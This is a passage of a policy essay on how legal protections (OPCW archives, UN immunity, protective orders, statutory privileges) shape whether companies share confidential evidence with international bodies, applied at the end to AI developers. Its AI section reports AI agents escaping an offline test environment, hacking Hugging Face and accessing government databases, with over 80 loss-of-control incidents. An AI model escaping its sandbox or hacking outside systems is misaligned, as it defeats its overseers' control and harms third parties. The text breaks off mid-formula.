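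An English court will exclude a document under this protection only if the recipient knew that the official had no authority to hand it over. Suppose the analyst, while still working at the OPCW, gave the report to an outside engineer who was advising on the valve. The engineer could reasonably assume that this was part of the analyst's job, and the court could then use the report. A neighbour who received it anonymously by post would find it harder to argue that the disclosure seemed authorised. The Tin Council won the point about stolen documents but gained little from it, because the Lords found that its officials had supplied the disputed papers with its authority.

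Wide publication can also end the protection. The *Bancoult* case concerned the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean. Britain removed the inhabitants between 1971 and 1973 and declared a marine reserve there in 2010. An American embassy cable, which WikiLeaks passed to newspapers, suggested that a British official had seen the reserve as a way to stop the islanders returning. The islanders' representative wanted to use the cable in court, but the British government objected that it belonged to the embassy's inviolable archives.

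The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the islanders' representative could use the cable. The government had not shown that the leak came from the London embassy, since the cable had also gone to Washington and elsewhere. The judges added that publication had destroyed any confidentiality worth protecting, and that the representative was not responsible for the leak. Sumption distinguished this kind of publication from disclosure to a few people. The ruling did not help the islanders much, because the court concluded that the cable would not have changed the outcome.

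An English court would probably let the neighbours use the safety report if the analyst posted it online, but probably not if the analyst showed it only to them and they knew that this was unauthorized.

American law is less clear, because the 1945 act on international organizations makes archives inviolable but has no rule on leaked copies. The best-known American dispute over a former official's copies concerned Robert Parton, an investigator for the UN's inquiry into the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil during the sanctions of the 1990s to pay for food and medicine. Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, led the inquiry.

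Parton resigned in April 2005 because he believed the inquiry had been too gentle with the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, over a contract for a company that had employed Annan's son. He took thousands of pages with him. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Oil-for-Food Inquiry Papers* reports that the material included transcripts of four interviews with Annan, drafts of the inquiry's interim report, notes from meetings and some audiotapes. Parton had signed a confidentiality agreement. The UN also regarded him as an "expert on mission" and therefore immune.

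On 29 April the House International Relations Committee subpoenaed Parton and instructed him not to tell the UN. He delivered several boxes the following week, under threat of contempt of Congress. His lawyer said that the UN and the inquiry had not answered requests for guidance. A lawyer for the inquiry replied that she had explicitly told him Parton was immune.

Two more committees had issued subpoenas. On 9 May the UN asked the federal court in Washington to stop Parton from complying, and he agreed to a temporary restraining order. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United Nations v. Parton* (2005), an order of 16 May, the restraining order made no finding on whether the UN was right and did not bind members of Congress or their staff acting officially. The House committee refused to return what it already had, according to The Washington Times (2005).

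Judge Ricardo Urbina did let the UN inspect and copy everything that Parton had taken. The UN did not know exactly which papers were missing, and said that some might identify confidential witnesses whose lives could be at risk. Urbina thought the UN was better able than Parton to judge the danger. With the copies, the UN could warn its witnesses, but it still had no way to get the papers back from Congress.

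The dispute ended with a deal in September. JURIST's *Congress retaining UN Oil-for-Food documents for own investigations* (2005) reports that Congress would keep the 16,000 pages until its investigations finished and then return them. Parton agreed to let all three committees interview him, and the UN dropped its claim that he had broken his confidentiality agreement.

So no judge decided whether the UN's immunity would have defeated the subpoenas. In practice, Congress won, partly because American courts are very reluctant to interfere with a committee's investigation. A committee that wanted the safety report could likewise subpoena an American analyst. The analyst would have to choose between displeasing the OPCW and risking prison for contempt, and the plant's owner would have no say in the decision.

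In the neighbours' lawsuit, the analyst's copy would matter most if the company had withheld the original report. Even if the judge refused to admit the leaked copy, the neighbours would know which document to ask for, and the company could hardly deny that it existed.

### Protective orders and statutory privileges

The owner's main remedy in the lawsuit is a protective order, which requires it to show good cause by explaining what harm disclosure would do. It could probably get an order that lets only the neighbours' outside lawyers and technical experts see the temperatures and pressures. It would have more trouble restricting the passage on the ignored warnings, because that passage is embarrassing but reveals no commercial secret.

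The protection weakens as the case approaches trial. Judges readily keep documents confidential while the parties exchange them, but usually require stronger reasons to seal evidence that a decision depends on. People suing the same company elsewhere can ask the judge to let them see the documents. A federal grand jury investigating the accident as a crime may also obtain them, because several appeals courts have held that its subpoena overrides a civil protective order.

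Lawyers also make mistakes. In a patent case between Apple and Samsung, Apple gave the confidential terms of its licence with Nokia to Samsung's outside lawyers only. The lawyers failed to black out all the terms in an expert's report and put it where Samsung employees could read it. The court later ordered the law firm to pay about $2 million in costs. A penalty like this is a real deterrent, but Samsung's employees had already been able to see the terms.

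A company can also defend its information when a journalist asks the US government for it. Under a 1987 executive order, the agency must normally notify the company and consider its objections before releasing confidential commercial information. If the agency decides to release it anyway, the company can ask a court to overturn the decision, as the Supreme Court accepted in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). The company therefore has more say over the US government's copy than over the OPCW's.

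Only a legislature can reliably protect the original. Less than a year after St. Regis lost in 1961, Congress amended the census law to make the copies of census reports that companies keep immune from legal process. The chemical weapons statute does not appear to contain a similar provision. If it did, the owner could refuse to hand over its copy of a declaration, but the neighbours could still demand the production records it was based on.

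The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 also protects voluntary reports. An American hospital can send an analysis of a medical error to a specially listed safety organization, and the analysis is then generally privileged in lawsuits, including the copy the hospital keeps. The patient's medical record stays open to discovery, so an injured patient can still find out what happened. A similar law for chemical plants could protect the engineers' criticism of their managers while leaving the valve's maintenance records available to the neighbours.

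Congress has also enacted selective waiver for banks. A bank that shows privileged material to a federal, state or foreign banking supervisor as part of supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. This is probably the closest American model for sharing legal advice with an authority abroad, but it preserves only privileges the bank already had. If the thiodiglycol plant had the same protection, its lawyer's opinion would stay out of the lawsuit, but the neighbours would still get the engineers' findings.

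## How chemical and pharmaceutical companies judged the protections

Two American industries had to decide whether protections like these were good enough. In April 1997 chemical manufacturers urged the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention. A few years later drug makers opposed part of a similar inspection system in a draft agreement on biological weapons. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, although the draft's confidentiality rules followed those of the chemical treaty.

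### Why chemical companies wanted the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) represented most of the industry. Its 193 members had more than 90 percent of American capacity for basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The association had taken part in the negotiations for years. According to Greco, Western chemical associations met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva and submitted joint proposals in June 1991 for verifying that plants were not making weapons.

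Nine days before the Senate vote, CMA's president, Fred Webber, explained its position at a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). He said CMA had at first shared many of the critics' worries, had helped draft the inspection and record-keeping rules, and had tested them repeatedly. He described protecting confidential business information as CMA's "top priority".

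Among other things, the industry obtained a narrow treaty. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 American sites to file declarations, but more than 90 percent of them would only fill in a three-page form with their location and approximate output, without naming any chemicals. Webber counted only about 200 facilities that would have to both report and accept inspections.

He also told the senators that companies could negotiate facility agreements and that inspectors would be personally liable for disclosing secrets. Both claims overstated the protections, because the government negotiates the agreements and inspectors normally have immunity. The administration's bill would at least let a company help prepare its agreement and attend the talks, but Congress did not pass an implementing law until 1998. That law included a right to compensation for leaks.

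CMA had supported the treaty even when it expected to lose some secrets. Will Carpenter of Monsanto, a leader of the industry's work on the treaty, said in 1989 that companies like his had accepted that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber replied that Carpenter had spoken in the middle of the negotiations and was now satisfied with the protections.

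Some companies were not reassured by the protections. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm, worried that an inspector could copy a process after seeing how the company arranged its equipment and what temperatures it used. Kathleen Bailey, who worked at a national laboratory, described a mock inspection of a rocket-propellant plant. Samples the team collected outside the building revealed the ingredients and classified details of the process. An official replied that the Defense Department had developed procedures to limit what inspectors could learn from their instruments. Those procedures would not stop someone who secretly took a sample home.

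The treaty also threatened companies in countries that stayed out. Three years after it took effect, members would have to stop trading chemicals on its second schedule with non-members. CMA first estimated that this would put $600 million of American exports at risk, then corrected the figure to $500–600 million of exports and imports combined. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee and opposed the treaty, said that more than half of this came from a single pesticide, amiton, which American firms sold mainly to countries outside the treaty anyway. Webber had no immediate answer and promised an analysis, which was not available when the committee printed its record.

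Even the original $600 million was only 1 percent of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports. Webber was more afraid that trading partners would impose broader trade barriers. Germany had already announced new restrictions on trade with non-members starting on 29 April 1997, when the treaty would take effect with or without the United States. The fear of such barriers helps explain why CMA pressed so hard for a vote that spring, but not why Carpenter had been willing to give up secrets eight years earlier.

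Opponents of the treaty suspected a less respectable commercial motive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* linked CMA's support to the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called such charges shameful and pointed to the industry's support for export controls. Under questioning, he admitted that CMA had joined a coalition backing a bill to reduce those controls, but denied that CMA wanted to lift them for the ingredients of chemical weapons. Easier trade was probably part of the treaty's appeal to the companies, but this does not show that they wanted to arm Iran.

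There is less direct evidence that CMA supported the treaty to improve its reputation. Webber said the industry had a "special responsibility" because others could turn its products into weapons. Iraq had built its chemical arsenal in the 1980s partly with materials and equipment from Western companies, so American manufacturers had good reason to show that they opposed chemical weapons. But no one at the hearing gave reputation as CMA's motive, so this explanation is an inference.

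The industry does not appear to have regretted its choice. In a Supreme Court brief excerpted in Waxman (2013), *American Chemistry Council, Amicus Curiae*, CMA's successor defended the federal law that carries out the treaty.

### The confidentiality rules in the biological draft

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement that would create one. Governments would declare certain laboratories and factories each year, and could request an investigation if they suspected a violation. Inspectors would also visit declared sites even if no one had alleged a violation, to check whether the declarations were reasonable or to clear up a question about one.

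In *Article IV*, Pearson and Sims (2000) compare the confidentiality rules in the early 2000 draft with those of the chemical treaty. The drafters had copied much of the treaty's text and tightened it in several places.

| | OPCW | Biological draft, early 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to a company | A factor in the OPCW's policy, but not in the treaty's annex | A factor in the draft itself |
| Staff with access to secrets | A state gets 30 days' notice, but can reject only inspectors | A state gets 30 days' notice and can reject anyone |
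| Staff secrecy agreements | Last five years after employment | Never expire |
| Access for outside experts | The state gets notice | The state must consent |
| Liability for leaks by staff | The OPCW accepts none | No such exclusion in the confidentiality articles |
| Reports to all members | General results of verification | Reports on individual visits and investigations |

The draft would also have required staff to get the director general's approval before giving talks or interviews about the organization's work. Pearson and Sims attribute some of the tighter wording to confidentiality being a greater concern than it was in the chemical negotiations. They worried less about leaks than about rules so detailed that the new organization could not work efficiently.

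The last row of the table is the main exception. All members would have received reports on individual visits, and negotiators had not yet agreed on a sentence requiring the organization to edit out confidential information. That would have worried any company whose factory appeared in a report. But negotiators could have fixed this with one sentence, and only ten disputed passages remained in the confidentiality text.

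### What the drug companies opposed

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main association of large drug companies, did not oppose international inspections in general. It had supported the chemical treaty, as had the Biotechnology Industry Organization, and it accepted two of the three main parts of the biological protocol.

In August 2000, members of PhRMA's committee on the subject and arms control experts from the Federation of American Scientists jointly published *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000). Both groups supported annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations. They disagreed about visits made without an accusation, which the arms control experts considered essential. The industry thought the value of these visits did not justify the risk to companies'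 secrets and reputations.

Other trade groups took the same position. In a letter of 24 July that Seachrist reported for the industry news service BioWorld, life-science associations argued that random visits and visits to clarify a declaration were both unlikely to catch violators.

PhRMA also wanted several governments to approve any investigation before it started, and declarations to contain no confidential business information. It would allow voluntary educational visits. PhRMA declined to testify at a hearing in September 2000, but Roger Majak, an assistant secretary of commerce, listed these conditions there. The House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001) records his testimony.

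### Weaker rules or more valuable secrets

Weak confidentiality rules don't explain this opposition well, since the draft was stricter than the chemical treaty on most points. Klotz and colleagues described its managed-access rules as nearly identical to those the chemical industry had helped write.

PhRMA's representatives wanted changes to American law more than to the international rules. They wanted the manager of a private site, rather than the government, to decide what visitors could see. They also wanted companies to have the right to approve any declaration about their facilities and to comment on proposed inspectors. These demands address a gap in the OPCW system, which gives most rights to states instead of companies. The article said that meeting them would ease the industry's concerns and promote further support, but it did not say that the industry would then accept visits that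 weren't prompted by an accusation.

Distrust of an untested organization doesn't explain the drug makers' refusal well either. CMA had endorsed the chemical treaty before the OPCW inspected any plants. By September 2000, the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, had interviewed seven American chemical companies after OPCW inspections. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, and none reported bad publicity. The sample was small, and a company might not yet have known about a leak. Even so, drug makers refused in 2000, when they had more evidence than chemical companies had in 1997.

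The value of their secrets is a better explanation. Majak told the committee that much of chemical production was already public, and that a plant's remaining secrets often lay in one catalyst or technique that was easy to hide from inspectors. At a biological site, confidential information was more widespread and could be in the genes of a living organism. An inspector who took a sample might be able to grow the product. In a 1999 law, Congress warned that a company could lose billions of dollars if a bacterial strain got out during arms control monitoring.

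Suppose each visit has one chance in 10,000 of exposing a company's main secret. If the secret is worth $10 million, the expected loss is $1,000 a visit, which a company could easily ignore. If it is worth $1 billion, the expected loss is $100,000, close to the $107,000 that a company spent on the most expensive inspection in the General Accounting Office's sample. The same confidentiality rules can therefore be good enough for one industry and not for another.

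Washington had already ruled out sampling at biological sites, which weakens this argument. Without samples, a visitor could still learn something from the equipment and records, but much less. PhRMA also accepted investigations, which would have been more intrusive than the visits it opposed. It probably did so because an investigation required an accusation and, if PhRMA got the rules it wanted, the approval of other governments, so a company could expect never to face one.

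Drug makers also feared for their reputations. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, so an innocent factory can look suspicious. Bailey told the Senate in 1997 that Russian officials had visited an American pharmaceutical company and then announced to the press outside that it was involved in making biological weapons. The American press did not pick up the story, but a company that sells medicines would not want to rely on that. Confidentiality rules do little against a false accusation and may make it harder for outsiders to check the evidence.

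### The benefits of joining

Chemical companies faced trade restrictions if the United States stayed out of the chemical treaty, which was about to take effect whatever the Senate did. Drug companies do not appear to have faced a comparable penalty if the country rejected the biological protocol. Its negotiators worked by consensus, so American refusal could prevent the protocol from existing at all. Drug companies therefore had little reason to worry about being left out.

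Majak suggested that inspections could help confirm that American companies had nothing to do with biological weapons, which would be useful after a suspicious outbreak of disease. PhRMA evidently gave this benefit less weight than the risk of a false accusation. Its members were known for curing disease, and few people suspected them of making weapons.

The industry also doubted that the visits would make anyone safer. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, partly agreed. He did not expect inspectors to find a "smoking gun", but thought that the protocol would make a secret programme more complicated and expensive. When the committee's chairman summed up his case as "it won't do much, but it's better than nothing", Mahley nodded. A government might accept a small security benefit spread over the whole country, but that benefit would be less persuasive to a company that had to risk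 its most valuable strain.

### The government's own objections

The United States had earlier been more open to a protocol. According to the Arms Control Association, it took part in an expert study of verification under the first President Bush, and the Clinton administration accepted the study's conclusion that useful measures were available. But by September 2000 the administration had serious reservations. Mahley said that Washington had never judged the protocol capable of effectively verifying the ban, because a small programme could be dangerous and easy to hide. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to guarantee them access to biotechnology, which would have weakened American export controls. The Defense Department also did not want to reveal gaps in American defences against germ weapons.

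Mahley announced the rejection for the new Bush administration on 25 July 2001. He said the draft would do little to deter violators and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Protecting companies' secrets was thus one of the official reasons, but the government would probably have rejected the draft even if PhRMA had supported it, because better protection for a drug company's strains would not have settled the disputes over verification or export controls.

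It is difficult to tell whether PhRMA influenced the American government or the reverse. In 2000 the American position already matched PhRMA's on several points, including opposition to routine or random visits and the need for other governments to approve an investigation. Officials may have adopted these positions to please the industry or to protect their own laboratories too. Either way, the government's objections do not explain PhRMA's opposition to the visits, because the association gave its own reasons.

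### Were the confidentiality terms necessary or sufficient?

The biological case shows that good confidentiality rules were not enough to win over an industry. Drug makers were offered rules stricter than the OPCW's in most respects, but still rejected visits that were not prompted by an accusation.

Neither case shows whether the rules were necessary, because nobody offered either industry a treaty without them. CMA called confidentiality its top priority, which suggests that it would have fought such a treaty. But Carpenter's 1989 remark suggests that CMA would at least have tolerated imperfect protection. Given PhRMA's demands, drug companies would very probably have rejected inspections with no protection.

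The two industries differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate one cause. Chemical companies had less valuable secrets at each site, a stronger reason to join and a larger part in writing the rules. PhRMA's support for the chemical treaty is more informative because it allows a comparison within one industry. Drug companies accepted similar confidentiality rules when routine inspections would mostly happen at other companies' plants, but objected when inspectors would visit their own. This suggests that the likely number of visits and the value of what visitors might see mattered more than the wording of the rules.

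Closer involvement in writing the rules might have changed some minds in industry. The 1999 law called for trial visits to industrial sites during the negotiations, but by September 2000 the Commerce Department had not managed to hold one at a private biological facility. It had nearly arranged one, but the site was sold and the new owners were less willing. Later the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, invited more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from the pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries to plan their own trial inspections, modeled on the chemical industry's earlier work. They agreed, which shows some willingness among individual experts, but this did not commit their companies to letting inspectors in.

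## What these protections would and would not do for AI developers

A developer that gave confidential evidence to an international body would face a choice much like the one chemical and drug companies faced. But an AI developer's secrets are easier to copy, and courts and investigators are already demanding some of them.

### Discovery against AI companies

News organizations and authors are suing OpenAI in New York for training its models on their work without permission. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the news organizations first asked for 120 million logs of users' ChatGPT conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order to produce all 20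 million.

The unrelated conversations were relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with newspapers and books, which bears on OpenAI's defence of fair use. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but he thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order were enough to protect it.

Judges sometimes refuse discovery requests because the material has little relevance or would take too much work to review, but usually not because of secrecy alone. Wang, for example, would not make The New York Times produce material from its own internal AI tools. According to Mondaq's *Litigation Minute*, the newspaper said that the material had little to do with the case and that reviewing about 80,000 entries would take more than 1,300 hours.

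Parties in one case can also obtain evidence from another. In May 2026 a court ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs the testimony that three executives gave in a separate lawsuit by Elon Musk (Weld, *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*, 2026). In August OpenAI was still fighting sanctions over the 20 million conversations and denied violating an order to preserve evidence (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

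The opponent can also be another technology company. Apple accuses OpenAI of using former Apple employees to obtain its secrets. *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* (Schliep, 2026) reports that a judge told OpenAI in October to produce some documents on a faster timetable.

### The investigations after July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Some broke out of an offline test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Members of a Senate subcommittee soon wrote to OpenAI's chief executive demanding information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*, and the Iowa Attorney General joined a coalition of states calling for transparency. A nonprofit group asked a court to stop the agents from hacking again. OpenAI called that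 suit meritless, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

California went furthest, announcing a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and suing the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications".

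The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI had made only 27 of them public, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a summary of an NBC News report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. If these figures are right, OpenAI knew of more than 50 incidents that outside scientists had no chance to study and that an international panel on AI risks would want to see.

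The complaint's objection about "external communications" also matters for such a panel. A regulator that demands a developer's messages to outsiders would probably also demand the developer's letters to the panel, and could get them from the developer.

The state is seeking court orders, the return of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court might count violations differently, but the orders and the return of profits are probably the larger threat. No court has ruled on the allegations.

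OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company would continue to "share information" with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI published about the July incident. His quoted remarks don't mention immunity, so they reveal little about the terms OpenAI would want from an international body.

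### Theft by insiders

In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models, while working secretly with two Chinese technology companies.

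Prosecutors have since charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). The charge is unproven. According to Constantin (2026), *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, a court filing shows that he had a one-way ticket out of the country.

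Developers therefore already run some risk of losing secrets through their own staff. If a developer has a chance *p* of losing a secret in a given year and an independent recipient has a chance *q* of losing its copy, the combined chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If *p* is 2 percent and *q* is 0.1 percent, sharing raises the risk from 2 percent to about 2.1 percent. If *q* is 5 percent, the risk rises to about 6.9 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, but a developer has good reason to ask whether the recipient's security is at least as good as its own.

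### Why software secrets are different

A rival that steals the thiodiglycol plant's process parameters still has to build a reactor, buy raw materials and get the reaction to work. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, already has the finished product and needs only suitable software and enough chips to run it.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It would fit on a drive the size of a paperback and could be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. Because the developer still has the original, it may not notice that a copy was stolen. It also can't recall the copy, and a thief can usually retrain a model to ignore its safeguards.

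Training methods are more like the chemical plant's recipe. A valuable method, such as which data to use at which stage of training, may be short enough to remember. But training methods become outdated sooner than chemical recipes, so it would matter less in AI than in chemistry that a secrecy agreement like the OPCW's ends five years after an employee leaves.

Leaks would also be harder to prove. If a rival adopts a chemical company's method soon after an inspection, the timing can help the company's case in an American court. The same timing would prove little in AI, because several laboratories often develop similar methods within months of one another.

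### Who might receive the evidence

Four bodies are plausible recipients, and their legal positions differ greatly.

| | Secrecy rules | Protection from courts | Public access law |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The UN's general rules | The UN's immunity and inviolable archives | None for the UN Secretariat |
| International AI Safety Report | British government rules | No immunity of its own | British freedom-of-information law |
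| Network of national AI institutes | Each country's own | No immunity of its own | Each country's own |
| EU AI Office | The EU's AI Act | The EU's inviolable archives, subject to its Court of Justice | EU law on access to documents |

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarize existing research, so the panel was not designed to collect company secrets. A 2007 bulletin by the UN Secretary-General treats documents that outsiders supply in confidence as sensitive. It sets two levels of classification, both based on the damage a leak would do to the UN's work. The bulletin lacks detailed examples like the OPCW's for process data and customer lists. A developer would also need a separate agreement on who could read its evidence.

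The panel's legal protection is stronger. The 1946 convention should protect it, including its archives. Its members are probably "experts on missions", whose papers are also inviolable, which matters because many of them work at universities and may keep drafts on their own computers. The Secretary-General can waive an expert's immunity, and must do so if the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The US government's argument against UNRWA's immunity should pose little threat to a panel that only prepares studies.

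The International AI Safety Report is a regular scientific assessment by experts from many countries, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, part of a British ministry, has provided its secretariat. Because the report is a project rather than a treaty organization, confidential evidence sent to the secretariat would go to that ministry.

British freedom-of-information law exempts information that someone else supplied in confidence if the supplier could successfully sue over its release. This exemption would cover many documents from a developer, but it might not cover results that the institute obtained by testing a model itself. Officials would then have to rely on other exemptions, such as those for commercial interests or national security. Several of those require officials to weigh secrecy against the public interest.

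An American litigant would still find these files hard to get. The British government could claim sovereign immunity in an American court. If the litigant turned to an English court instead, the statute on evidence for foreign lawsuits does not allow orders that bind the Crown. But the British government could hand over the files voluntarily. In a lawsuit against the government, an English judge could also order disclosure, subject to public interest claims.

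The network of national AI institutes lets governments compare how they test models. It does not appear to be a legal entity separate from its members, so it has no common archive to protect. A test report in the American institute's files is subject to American freedom-of-information law, demands from Congress and requests from litigants. That law's exemption for confidential commercial information would keep much of the report from journalists. If the institute sent the report to its British or Japanese counterpart, that country's rules would apply to the new copy.

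The EU AI Office has the most detailed rules. It is part of the European Commission, and Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to ask only for information it strictly needs. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it adequately. The law on public access to EU documents has an exception for commercial interests, but that exception does not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

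EU archives are inviolable, but the Court of Justice can order the Commission to help a national judge, as it did in the Dutch fishing-quota case. A company can also sue the EU in that court for damage its institutions cause. In the 1970s Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission evidence of illegal pricing. The Commission later gave Hoffmann-La Roche documents that helped the company identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the Court held the Commission liable but halved the compensation because Adams had been careless too.

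These protections have a drawback for developers because the AI Office is also a regulator. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and have the Commission fine its developer. A developer may therefore hesitate to volunteer evidence of its own mistakes, even if it trusts the office to keep its secrets from competitors.

### Four kinds of evidence and five threats

| | Hacking | Insider leaks | Rival governments | Subpoena of the recipient | Subpoena of the developer |
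|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Leave the file with the developer | Test without access to the file | No copy to circulate | No copy to produce | Inspection under a strict protective order |
| Training methods | Read on site | Secrecy agreements; a right to reject readers | A right to reject readers; no circulation | Inviolable archives | Protective order |
| Dangerous-capability results | Isolated storage; scores without transcripts | Access by need; logs of readers | Summaries only | Inviolable archives | Protective order for technical details |
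| Incident logs | Wait until the flaws are fixed | Access by need; remove names and passwords | Summaries only | Inviolable archives | Little without a new statute |

Immunity helps only against disclosure forced through the courts, not against theft by hackers or foreign intelligence services. The recipient's own security matters more against theft, and so does a decision not to collect a file at all.

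An international body could seldom justify holding a model's weights, since it can learn most of what it needs by querying the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency that would grow out of the network of institutes. Belfield expects independent safety tests to require "structured access" to a model and perhaps its weights. Even then, the testers could work on the developer's computers. Belfield noted that no company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, which would probably be enough to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal staff. A small international secretariat would be unlikely to do better.

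Training methods are harder to protect from the people who read about them. A developer would want the right to reject individual readers, as vaccine makers can at WHO, especially readers from a rival company or a country trying to catch up. The UN panel's members come from every region, which is good for its legitimacy but makes this right more important. The simplest precaution is not to share training methods unless they explain a particular risk, since a panel can usually study what a model does without knowing how its developer built it.

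Tests for dangerous capabilities check, for example, whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer. A competitor would learn something from the scores, but an attacker could learn from the transcripts how to do these things. A panel could therefore receive the scores and a description of the method, and read selected transcripts on the premises.

Lawsuits are a more serious threat here than espionage, because a dated record of a poor score may show that the developer knew of a danger before it released the model. Inviolable archives would protect only the panel's copy, so a plaintiff could still demand the original from the developer.

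Incident logs are the most awkward evidence to share because they can contain stolen passwords, unfixed software flaws and other people's private data. The California complaint describes unauthorized access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. A panel would have to remove such details before circulating a log, and might need to wait until the victims had repaired their systems.

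Developers do not control all the evidence about an incident. Hugging Face has its own records of the attack on its systems, and a court or a journalist can ask for them. Secrecy rules for a developer's copy of the evidence would protect the developer most in incidents that stayed inside the company, which outsiders are also least likely to discover.

### Review on the premises and in sealed computers

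Proposals for verifying AI treaties discuss hacking and leaks at greater length than lawsuits. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that governments could reduce the secrecy problem to one that nuclear inspectors have already managed, but only if someone first develops ways to inspect AI chips without exposing the data and software on them. States disclosed the locations of nuclear plants and even missile bases, so they could probably disclose the locations of data centres.

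Belfield describes a method of sending mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with a secret training run can't solve them in time, so the auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. This would protect a developer's secrets very well, but a scientific panel would learn little from it, because a puzzle solved on time gives no information about whether a model is dangerous.

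Other proposals would give inspectors more access to the company. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code. They acknowledge that states may find on-site inspections intrusive. They also want governments to reward insiders who report violations. This could conflict with confidentiality rules like the OPCW's, which have no exception for leaks in the public interest. An AI treaty that included both would have to specify whom insiders may report to.

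Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the most intrusive scheme of the four. Large groups of chips would operate only in monitored facilities, and at first inspectors would have continuing physical access to them. They concede that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider that risk acceptable to prevent a catastrophe. A developer that doubts the catastrophe would happen would be less willing to accept the risk. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, expect nations to allow transparency roughly in proportion to the danger they perceive.

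A scientific panel could use simpler tools. In the copyright cases, OpenAI let the plaintiffs' experts search training data on computers it controlled, so the company kept control of the data. In November 2024, the plaintiffs' lawyers said OpenAI engineers had erased some of the experts' work. The lawyers did not claim the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI disputed their account. A panel that worked this way would at least need a protected place for its own notes.

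Secure computing environments are meant to remove the need for this trust. The processor encrypts the data in memory and signs a statement of which program it is running. The developer loads the weights, the panel loads its test questions, and both check the statement before releasing the keys that decrypt them. Neither sees the other's material, and the only output is the kind of result both agreed to in advance.

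A narrow output makes it practically impossible to steal the weights through the test itself. If each of 1,000 tests returns a whole-number score from 0 to 100, the results carry at most

1,000 × log<sub>2</sub> 101 ≈ 6,658 bits,

which is less than 900 bytes. The weights in the earlier example take up two trillion. If the panel reads the model's full answers instead, much more can leak, because a competitor can train a cheaper model on a large enough collection of them.

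The panel can also check later that the developer tested the right file without keeping a copy. The developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights,

*c* = *H*(*w*, *r*),

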